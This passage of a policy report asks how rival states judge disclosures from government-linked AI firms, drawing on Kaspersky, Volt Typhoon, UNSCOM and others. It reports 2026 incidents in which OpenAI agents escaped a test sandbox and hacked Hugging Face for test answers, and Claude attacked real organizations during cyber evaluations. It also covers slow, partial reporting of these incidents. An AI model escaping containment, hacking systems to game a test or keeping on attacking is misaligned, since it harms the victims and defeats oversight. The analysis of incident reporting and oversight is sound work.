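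The two explanations overlap, because American policy created the technical problem. Ten years of inspection gave Britain reliable knowledge of Huawei's software, but Britain based its decision on other grounds. Good inspection is therefore not always enough to settle the matter.

### Kaspersky's offer to open its code

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried to win back American trust by inviting inspection. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using its products because of alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the retailer Best Buy stopped selling them, Meyer (2017) reported in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again*. That October the company promised an independent review of its source code, with reviews of its updates and threat-detection rules to follow. Kaspersky's *Trust first* (2017) also announced rewards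 of up to $100,000 for reports of serious flaws and three centers where customers and governments could examine the company's work. In 2018 it said it would store customer data in Zurich, where an independent organization would supervise access and every use would be recorded, according to Fortune (2018).

In a later assessment of 14 security companies, which Kaspersky itself publicized, only three offered such centers. But few people visited Kaspersky's. The trade site B2B Cyber Security counted just over 25 visits since 2018, mostly by corporate customers.

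In June 2024 the United States banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity software for everyone in the country. The US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) explains why inspection had not helped. Russian law obliges the company to assist Russia's security service, and Kaspersky did not dispute this. Antivirus software runs at the deepest level of a computer, where it can read every file. It also needs constant updates, so a clean review of the current software gives little assurance about later updates.

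The department argued that Kaspersky could do harm that even a complete inspection of its code would not reveal. The company could delay the update that would protect a particular customer from Russian hackers, or tell Russian intelligence which computers were running software with a known weakness.

Kaspersky (2024) replied that it had proposed having a trusted third party verify its products, and that the US government had acted on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate. The published decision is based on what Russia could make the company do, and cites no case in which Kaspersky had done it. The department put its detailed answers to the company's proposals in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how good those proposals were.

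The war in Ukraine did not start the process that led to the ban, though it may have sped up the ban and made it stricter. The Justice Department had asked for the review in August 2021, six months before the full-scale invasion, although the first subpoena came three months after the invasion.

The US ban on Kaspersky's software has an exception that is directly relevant to AI firms. Americans may still buy the company's threat intelligence, training and advice, as long as these are "purely informational or educational in nature". Readers can check a report against other evidence or ignore it, but software acts on a computer whether or not its owner trusts the maker. The exception shows that a government can consider a firm completely exposed to a hostile state and still see little danger in its information, though it does not mean the government endorses that information.

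### Microsoft and Volt Typhoon

Microsoft's reports on hackers are the nearest precedent for Anthropic's. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. It judged with "moderate confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Microsoft was also a major Pentagon supplier, and a few months earlier it had won a share of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

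American agencies and their partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint advisory on the group the same day, which made it easier for the Chinese foreign ministry to dismiss the findings. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the publications a collective disinformation campaign and said the involvement of companies showed that Washington was opening new channels for disinformation beyond its own agencies. Her response attacked a firm's independence much more directly than the ministry's reply to Anthropic in 2025, when the company had published alone.

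In April, July and October 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center followed with three reports on the affair. It argued that the technical traces pointed to Dark Power, a criminal ransomware group. It claimed that American agencies and companies had invented the link to Beijing to win larger budgets and contracts and to save a surveillance law that Congress was about to debate. In October it added that US intelligence had tools for making its own hacking look like someone else's.

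The Chinese center is a state body, so a reader in Brazil or India had two interested parties to choose between. Microsoft had published the commands the hackers used, and network owners could search their records for them. But the group mostly used tools already built into Windows and sent its traffic through hijacked home and office routers, so network owners could find that someone had broken in without learning who it was. To identify the hackers, outsiders needed evidence that Microsoft and the governments mostly did not publish.

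Audiences reacted in line with their interests. Allied governments repeated the accusation and told operators to look for intruders, and the FBI removed malicious software from hundreds of American routers. The Chinese government kept denying the accusation in public. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had discussed the hacks at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took their remarks as an indirect admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan.

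That account depends on American sources and their reading of an ambiguous conversation. If it is right, Beijing never doubted Microsoft's report and alleged collusion only because the claim was useful with other audiences. Microsoft's government ties would then have affected what Beijing argued more than what it believed. Third countries lacked Beijing's inside knowledge, and the argument was partly aimed at them.

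### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, was supposed to answer only to the Security Council, but it depended on governments, which lent it most of its experts and continued to pay them. The United States flew a spy plane for it, and Western intelligence agencies helped it interpret what it collected.

UNSCOM's inspectors would have struggled without some of this help. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons program from them for four years, and UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi communications to learn how officials moved evidence before a search. But many of the people who concealed weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could help a government that wanted to overthrow or kill him.

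Iraq had long accused UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, of spying, and temporarily expelled its American members in late 1997. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. According to The Washington Post, US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission's leaders, and had used it to spy on the Iraqi military. American officials acknowledged some intelligence work with UNSCOM and said it was meant to support the inspections. By then UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and it never returned to Iraq.

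Most members of the Security Council could not check UNSCOM's findings in Iraq themselves and had to decide how far to trust the inspectors, which is why the revelations of espionage did so much damage. The fault was also partly outside the commission's control. If its leaders did not know about the spying equipment, they could have honestly but wrongly denied that anyone was using their work for espionage.

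The spying was only part of the problem. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, years before the spying became public, because it had things to hide and later because it saw little prospect that sanctions would end. Russia, China and France had their own reasons for wanting the inspections wound down.

Still, the Security Council treated the ties as a defect. When it created a successor, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, it required the staff to be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. It also asked that they be recruited from as many countries as possible. The UN paid them with money from Iraqi oil sales. Hans Blix, who led the new commission, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return.

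Iraq admitted Blix's inspectors in November 2002, mainly because American troops were gathering nearby. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and reported no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The new rules made the inspectors more independent, and their reports were more accurate than the American intelligence that contradicted them. Neither their independence nor their accuracy was enough to persuade the American government, which had largely made up its mind.

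### Seismometers and satellites

Rivals have sometimes made good use of each other's technical information. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake sensors near each country's nuclear test site. By July, American seismologists were recording near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

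At the time, the Reagan administration opposed a ban on nuclear tests and argued that nobody could verify one well enough. The group wanted a ban, so it was not neutral, but it was independent of the US government. The Academy was a state institution and could not have let Americans near Semipalatinsk without approval from the Soviet leadership.

The credibility of the data depended more on the instruments than on who sponsored the project. Both the American and Soviet teams had the recordings, and any seismologist could analyze them. Ground motion is also difficult to fake, because stations around the world record the same large earthquakes. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, its officials protected the most sensitive facts by making the Americans switch off their equipment during tests. The Americans could still measure background noise and how well signals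 travel through Kazakh rock, which helped experts judge how small a hidden explosion distant stations could detect.

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified a treaty limiting the size of tests, with stronger verification. An earlier private project by scientists had shown that such access was possible. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had suspended tests in 1985 and wanted to show the world that he was serious. A leader with less to gain from openness would probably not have let the scientists in.

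The US military's satellite collision warnings come from the state itself. After an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided in February 2009, the military began checking every working satellite for possible collisions and warning the owners, including China. It first sent China's warnings through diplomats, but has sent them directly since about 2014.

China has several reasons to take a satellite collision warning seriously even though the Pentagon sends it. A collision would scatter debris that could destroy American satellites too, so Washington gains little by lying. Chinese operators know where their own satellites are and can track many other objects, so they would probably notice a series of invented alarms. Moving a satellite because of a wrong warning wastes some fuel, but that is a small loss. No good public record shows how often China acts on these warnings.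 China is still willing to receive them, but that is weaker evidence that it takes them seriously than a list of maneuvers would be.

The arrangement did not prevent a dispute over Starlink, the satellite internet network run by SpaceX, which also works for the Pentagon. In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. The complaint cited the US government's responsibilities, since the Outer Space Treaty makes states answerable for what their companies do in space. The US replied in January 2022 that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact. China said it had sent several emails and received no answer.

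China had a political reason to complain, because its military writers regard Starlink as a threat. But neither government denied that the satellites had been there. They disagreed about what distance was too close and whether anybody had read the emails. Contact has improved a little since then. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time, and had offered to move its own satellite.

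### Independence, checking and shared interest

| Case | State tie | Could the audience check? | Outcome | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Speck | NSA designed them | The design, but not what the NSA knew | One ISO committee refused, another accepted | Poor documentation |
| Huawei in Britain | Chinese jurisdiction | Yes, in depth, until US sanctions interfered | Trusted findings, then a 5G ban | US pressure |
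| Kaspersky | Russian jurisdiction | Code, but not future conduct | Software banned, information allowed | War in Ukraine |
| Volt Typhoon | Pentagon supplier, joint release | The break-ins, but hardly the culprit | Allies acted, Beijing alleged collusion | Beijing routinely denies hacking |
| UNSCOM | Seconded staff, hidden US spying | Barely, for most states | Inspections ended, new staffing rules | Iraqi obstruction |
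| Seismic stations | Private group, Soviet state academy | Yes, both sides had the data | Helped show that verification was possible | Gorbachev's policy |
| Satellite warnings | US military | Largely | China still receives them | Moving a satellite is cheap |

Information did not have to come from an independent source to be accepted, and independence did not guarantee that it would affect decisions. China accepts collision warnings from the US military, while UNMOVIC's much greater independence did not stop a war. Ties to a state did the most harm when the audience could not check what it was told, such as which attacks the NSA knew about or how UNSCOM's equipment was used. Hidden ties also did more damage than visible ones. Everybody knows who sends a collision warning, but the discovery of a secret arrangement inside UNSCOM made people doubt the work of inspectors who had no part in it.

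Checking worked well for facts about things that already existed. British inspectors could find out what was in Huawei's software, and seismologists could measure how Kazakh rock carries a signal. Checking worked badly for promises about what a company would do if its government gave it an order. AI developers make both kinds of statement. Foreign specialists can test a downloadable model, but they can't test whether its developer will later supply a different version to its home country's military.

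Shared interest seems to have mattered more than either, though the evidence for that is thin. In the two arrangements between rivals that worked, in Kazakhstan and in orbit, both sides wanted the information to be accurate. But those arrangements also had better data than most of the others, so it is unclear whether shared interest or better data explains their success. It is also easy to give a couple of good examples too much weight, because people remember successful cooperation between enemies partly for its rarity.

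The Starlink quarrel shows that an arrangement can fail even when both sides want to avoid a collision. The United States and China could both track the satellites, but they had not agreed on what counted as dangerous or made sure that someone would answer a message. Their new incident channel for AI has the same two gaps so far.

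## Would a rival believe that a break-in by an AI agent was an accident?

If an AI agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, broke into a rival country's systems, the rival would probably believe the developer's admission that its agent did it. If the developer supplied the Pentagon, the rival would find it harder to believe its reassurance that nobody meant it to happen. The United States and China would find it harder to agree about such a break-in than about the position of a satellite, which both can track, because the victim sees much the same traces as it would after an attack by foreign spies.

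In 2026, American developers disclosed a series of break-ins by AI agents. The best-documented victims were an American company and an allied government, both of which had less reason than Beijing to suspect Washington.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue.

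Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity only three days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for the logins its agents had used to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, because of the attack.

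A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, had entered the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI eventually reported this to an email address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Sam Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month without mentioning the breach (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026, citing The Guardian). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*,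 2026).

By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, months after they happened, and rated two of them critical (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

The Hugging Face affair also led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in two days among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude attacked real organizations during hacking exercises. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left Claude connected. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another,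 harmful code that it put online ran on 15 outside systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer traced it | When the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 10 July | 20 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had announced it on 16 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
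| Three organizations (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August | By September |

A government also reported one of these incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute announced that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Britain has less reason than Anthropic to protect the company's reputation, but Beijing would consider Britain's close alliance with the United States when judging the report.

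### How a rival might react

Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that people would have considered the Hugging Face break-in "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes her and describes a hypothetical crisis in which hackers without ties to any state use an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. In this scenario, China hawks blame Beijing, the president retaliates, and the two countries escalate.

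Shashank Joshi, The Economist's Washington bureau chief, replied that Americans were unlikely to wrongly blame China for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has mostly been limited. The essay's author answered that Joshi was counting on a president who listens to competent analysts.

Joshi's first point is less reassuring when the agent belongs to an AI developer. Chinese investigators who traced a break-in to an American military supplier would have the right culprit, but they could still be wrong about whether anyone had ordered it, which is much harder to establish. His second point still applies, since a Chinese government that suspected the break-in was deliberate might respond only with a protest or a hack of its own.

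Public comment on the real incident offers little guidance. Wei (2026) argued in a South China Morning Post column, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries should cooperate to manage the risks. But the victim was American, so a writer sympathetic to China could treat the incident as a lesson for others.

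### A hypothetical break-in at a Chinese power company

In an invented case, an American developer with Pentagon contracts is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves the test environment and enters the network of a power company in a Chinese province. It spends four days there copying files, including maintenance plans, but causes no power outages.

Chinese investigators would probably have the following evidence:

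- The intruder was skilled and worked day and night.
- Its connections led through rented servers to an American AI firm.
- It copied files about the power network, and nobody demanded a ransom.
- The firm works for the Pentagon, which has reportedly talked to AI companies about searching China's power grids for weaknesses.

A rival would not see the agent's instructions or the firm's internal alarms, and it could not know whether anyone in the US government had received the files the agent took.

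This evidence fits an accident, in which the agent was looking for a way to pass its test and broke into a system nobody had sent it to. It also fits an operation in which an American agency used the firm's model to map the grid and prepared the failed test as a cover story. The firm would call it an accident in either case. Beijing would also have to consider whether a real accident had become useful afterwards, because the files would now be on a military supplier's computers.

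The power company could investigate without American help. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack on its systems with American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. But Hugging Face still needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents had attacked it. A good investigation of the victim's computers may show everything the intruder did there without showing why it broke in.

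### Details that would separate an accident from an attack

A report that arrives before the victim has noticed anything would be strong evidence of an accident, because spies whose operation is still working have no reason to reveal it. Anthropic gave such a report to the two organizations it first managed to reach, neither of which had detected Claude. OpenAI did not give Hugging Face one because it didn't yet know about the break-in, and no public evidence suggests that anyone ordered the break-in. Beijing would therefore be wrong to treat the lack of an early warning as proof that a break-in was deliberate.

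With complete logs, Chinese engineers could compare the firm's record of the agent's actions with the power company's own records, hour by hour, and any gap would stand out. The agent's instructions would be harder to check because they existed only inside the firm. At best, the engineers could judge whether the agent's behavior made sense for the task it supposedly had. OpenAI's agents pass that test rather well. They improvised a message board, and 93% of the test problems they discussed there came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, which did nothing for their scores. A spy agency could invent such details, though they would be a strange choice.

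Even innocent firms have reasons to withhold logs. A full log shows how to break into computers and may expose other victims. Anthropic released one transcript and said in July that it had to hold back others to protect the organizations involved. US officials would probably object more strongly to giving a Chinese agency a working record of an American model's hacking.

The power grid is an obvious target for an intelligence service, so Beijing would learn more about intent from the agent's other victims. *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also interacted unexpectedly with American government sites. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) names the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. Washington had no reason to send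 a hacking agent to its own education department. If the agent in the invented case had also entered a Canadian university and a Texas hospital during the same test, anyone who suspected spying would have to explain those break-ins too. Spies might have used them as decoys, but each decoy would be another victim that could investigate, sue or talk to reporters.

An accident can also harm the developer. OpenAI paused some of its work on models, delayed the release of its Astra model, and received a subpoena from the attorney general of Alabama. Governments do not usually allow such harm to a valued supplier to protect a routine spying operation, though they could compensate it in secret.

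Most of this evidence would arrive too late for Chinese leaders' first decisions, because they might have to decide within days whether to retaliate. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in five weeks after admitting responsibility, and the subpoena came at about the same time. In the first days, Chinese leaders could know little more than whether the firm had warned them before they found the intruder, and perhaps the names of a few other victims.

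### Why a late or partial report fits both explanations

Suppose that Chinese analysts begin by giving the accident a 20% chance. They think that after an accident, the firm would report early 60% of the time and late 40% of the time. After a spying operation, they expect an early report 10% of the time, a late one 30% of the time, and silence otherwise. The numbers are made up, but they show how much timing could matter:

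| What the firm does | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|
| Reports before the victim notices | 60% |
| Reports late | 25% |

The late report hardly changes the analysts' minds because it is almost as likely after an operation as after an accident. An innocent firm may be late because it has not looked through its records or because its lawyers want a complete account, while a guilty one may have hoped that nobody would notice. Either explanation fits the 84 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email, and the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the break-in but had not told Australia.

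Partial reports have the same problem, and honest reports tend to change. OpenAI (2026) named only one outside victim, Hugging Face, when it first admitted its role on 21 July. A week later it added four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, also said an OpenAI agent had entered its systems. Anthropic's July report on the most serious of its first three cases described access to a company's data, and its September report added that Claude had deleted records.

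Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure and said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude had tended to ignore evidence that the internet was real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed, and attributed them to its wish to disclose quickly. The correction is to the company's credit and gives outside researchers more to work with. But a suspicious reader in Beijing would see a Pentagon supplier whose account became more damaging over two months.

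A firm could avoid some of this suspicion by first sending only the facts it is sure of, such as times and affected systems, and explaining later why it thinks the agent broke in. Beijing can check the times against its own records. It will most want to know why the break-in happened, but a confident early explanation that turns out to be wrong would do more harm than admitting that the firm does not know yet.

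### Who should send the message?

The firm could write to the power company itself. It has the logs, can answer technical questions, and can act quickly once it knows what happened. Anthropic contacted its victims three days after finding the incidents. But reaching the right person would be difficult. If a message to a friendly, English-speaking government could go unread for a day and a half, an American firm's email about a security hole might wait even longer at a Chinese power company, whose staff could reasonably mistake it for another attack. The firm also cannot speak for American intelligence. Developers often cannot see how the military uses their models, so a firm's statement that it did not send the agent would not rule out that someone else did.

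The US government could use the incident channel instead, once the two countries have settled who staffs it. Its message would reach officials with influence over retaliation, and the government could deny that any American agency was involved. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal Karson and Koh published before the September agreement, suggests that civilian agencies run such a line and that it carry only technical facts. The State Department would run the American side, with support from the government's AI testing center. Karson and Koh also recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies, because emergency lines between the two countries have a poor record. Calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a midair collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

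Karson and Koh would handle clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. That is sensible for a new channel, but in the hypothetical case Washington would be using a channel for accidents to discuss something Beijing may already consider an attack. Chinese officials could refuse to answer for that reason alone.

There is still a good case for sending a government message. Beijing would mainly want to know whether the American state was behind the break-in, and no company can answer that. Once a channel exists, Chinese officials would also wonder what Washington was avoiding if the firm wrote and Washington did not. And Washington would have a reason not to lie, because if a false denial came to light, Beijing would have little reason to believe the next alert, which might be one that Washington badly needed it to believe.

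The argument against having Washington vouch for the firm is that it would deny involvement whether or not it was involved. When the United States said it had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Beijing publicly rejected the explanation. A government that vouches for its own military supplier also makes the two look more like one organization, especially if officials seem to know a great deal about the firm's internal tests. Officials would have to check and edit the message, so it would probably be slower and shorter than the firm's own, and more like the late, partial reports that don't resolve a rival's doubts.

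Sending both messages would help if each sender kept to what it knows. The firm could contact the power company and China's national computer emergency team under its own name, giving the times of the break-in, the affected systems and a list of other victims. Washington could use the channel to say that the firm's notice is genuine, and that no American agency ordered the break-in or received the files. Chinese engineers could check the firm's message, and if it proved accurate, their government would have slightly more reason to take Washington's seriously.

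Two messages might look rehearsed. When Microsoft and American agencies published their findings on Volt Typhoon on the same day in 2023, Beijing called it a joint disinformation campaign. But those findings accused China, while here both senders would be admitting that an American system had done wrong, which they would have little reason to conspire about. Small contradictions between two hurried accounts might be a bigger danger. The firm should probably write first, without waiting for officials to approve the text.

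None of this would work if the agent had escaped from a classified military system that the firm could not see into. Washington could then offer Beijing only its word that the American military had broken into a Chinese power company by accident.

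## What does government partnership add to a firm's disclosures?

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise, arguing that a pause by one careful developer would achieve little while competitors kept going. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, along with safety goals that it describes as aims rather than firm commitments.

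The change may have been sensible, but a foreign government that had relied on the promise could do nothing about it. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has similarly left it free to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts this freedom a little. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

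Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies also decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of a test. Existing reporting laws have large gaps. California officials said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

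Partnership with a government can expose a firm to people who can check its statements and punish it for lying. The government may do this as a customer, a tester of models or a sponsor of voluntary commitments. It may also vouch for the firm's reports to another state.

| What the government adds | Who can enforce it | Against what | What a foreign government could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The buyer, the Justice Department and whistleblowers | False statements to the buyer | Settlements and bans, but few contract terms |
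| Model testing | Nobody, since the testers can only report | Wrong claims about abilities and safeguards | Whatever the testers or the firm publish |
| The White House Accord | Nobody in law, though officials can apply pressure | Missing controls and audits | Whether a firm names an auditor |
| The government's own word | The government that received it | False denials and broken promises by the state | The message, but little of the evidence |

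### Liability for lying to a customer

Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon that its model refuses to help design biological weapons, and the contract makes this a condition of payment. If the developer knows the statement is false and sends an invoice anyway, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The agency can also end the contract, and the government can bar the company from all federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Lying to a federal agency about something important is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, even if nobody required the statement.

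The False Claims Act also makes lies easier to detect. An employee who knows the truth can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of what it recovers. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, told the Pentagon that its own cybersecurity scored 104, close to the maximum of 110. A consultant it later hired put the score at minus 142. The company corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

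MORSECORP's score was a technical self-assessment that its customer could not easily check, much like a developer's account of a model's safeguards. No well-known case of this kind has yet concerned the safety of an AI model. Some may exist that outsiders cannot see, because courts keep whistleblowers' complaints sealed at first, sometimes for years.

A foreign reader benefits when a firm tells the public what it tells its government customer. If a company's system card gives the same refusal rate that the company certified to the Pentagon, the company cannot deceive Beijing without also deceiving its own government. Beijing would only have to believe that the Pentagon dislikes being cheated, not that it means well. Foreigners could see at least some of the punishments, because the Justice Department announces many settlements and the government publishes its list of barred contractors.

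This protection disappears if a developer's public statement differs from what it tells the Pentagon. The developer could give the Pentagon accurate results and publish flattering ones without cheating its customer, and a rival that cannot read the contract would not know they differed. The Pentagon might prefer that its rivals see the flattering version.

The government can also forgive a false statement. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if an agency keeps paying a contractor that it knows has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not important enough to support a claim. In 2023 the Court held that the Justice Department can usually have a whistleblower's case dismissed, even if the whistleblower objects. A standard Pentagon clause also forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about a contract without written approval, with a few exceptions.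 The AI firms' prototype agreements may use different wording, but secrecy rules for classified work are stricter.

A canceled contract is also hard to interpret from abroad, because the Pentagon can end most contracts for its own convenience, whether or not the firm lied. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its power as a customer to loosen the firm's limits on the use of its models rather than enforce them. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an opinion piece from the week of the ultimatum, argued that once a model is part of classified work, its developer has no practical way to check whether the military is using it lawfully. So a Chinese official could believe that a supplier would not dare lie to the Pentagon and still doubt that any limit on the Pentagon's own use of a model will last.

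### Government testers

Developers give some government specialists access that they would not give foreign ones. These specialists test a model, often before its release, by trying to make it do something dangerous. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer can fix the problem before the public gets the model. If the specialists publish their findings, readers can compare them with the developer's own.

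The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

Some published results have embarrassed the developers. In November 2024 the institute reported that publicly known tricks defeated the built-in safeguards of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. In 2025 CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A foreign government has good reason to believe such findings, because the US government gains little from announcing that American safeguards are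 weak.

A clean result from CAISI is less persuasive. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, he also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a regulator in Brussels or Beijing cannot treat it as neutral. CAISI has published critical evaluations of Chinese models, but its findings on American models often reach the public only through the developer's own system card, and the developer can leave out findings it dislikes.

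CAISI also has no power to punish developers that misreport its findings. A June 2026 executive order gave national-security agencies a 30-day window to examine the models most capable of hacking before their release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A firm that disliked the results could refuse to submit its next model, though it might hesitate to antagonize a department that can also restrict its exports.

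Beijing has another reason to be uneasy about early access. Specialists who test whether a model can break into a network also learn how to use it for that purpose. If US national-security agencies see the model a month before anyone else, Beijing may regard the test as a head start for American hackers. Even if the test is honest and its result accurate, Beijing will want to know who else in the US government saw the model.

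Testing by a second government helps with some of this. Superintelligence reports that Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute on the same day, and that the British one was deliberately broader. It is harder for a firm to hide a bad result that two governments know about, and the British institute has already announced that a Claude model misbehaved in the institute's tests. Officials in India or Brazil might find two sets of testers noticeably more convincing than one, but Chinese officials would probably focus mainly on the fact that the two governments are allies.

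### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess it too. An independent board committee is then to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

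The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

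Even if no law requires these arrangements, they could make a firm's public statements more reliable. A written standard makes it harder for managers to change a rule quietly. An auditor with other clients has its own reputation to protect. Because the auditor reports to the board committee, managers cannot easily soften its findings before the committee sees them. If the company then tells the public something that contradicts the auditor's report, a court could later obtain the report as evidence, and shareholders could sue directors who ignored it.

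The government announced no way to enforce the Accord's commitments. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse the models. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive claims by companies and could probably act against a firm that lied to customers about an audit. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually turn the commitments into law, but for now companies are not legally required to meet the deadlines.

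Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. This gap matters a great deal to readers abroad because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or choose a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Desai's own company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but her reading is easy to check against the two-page text. The Accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

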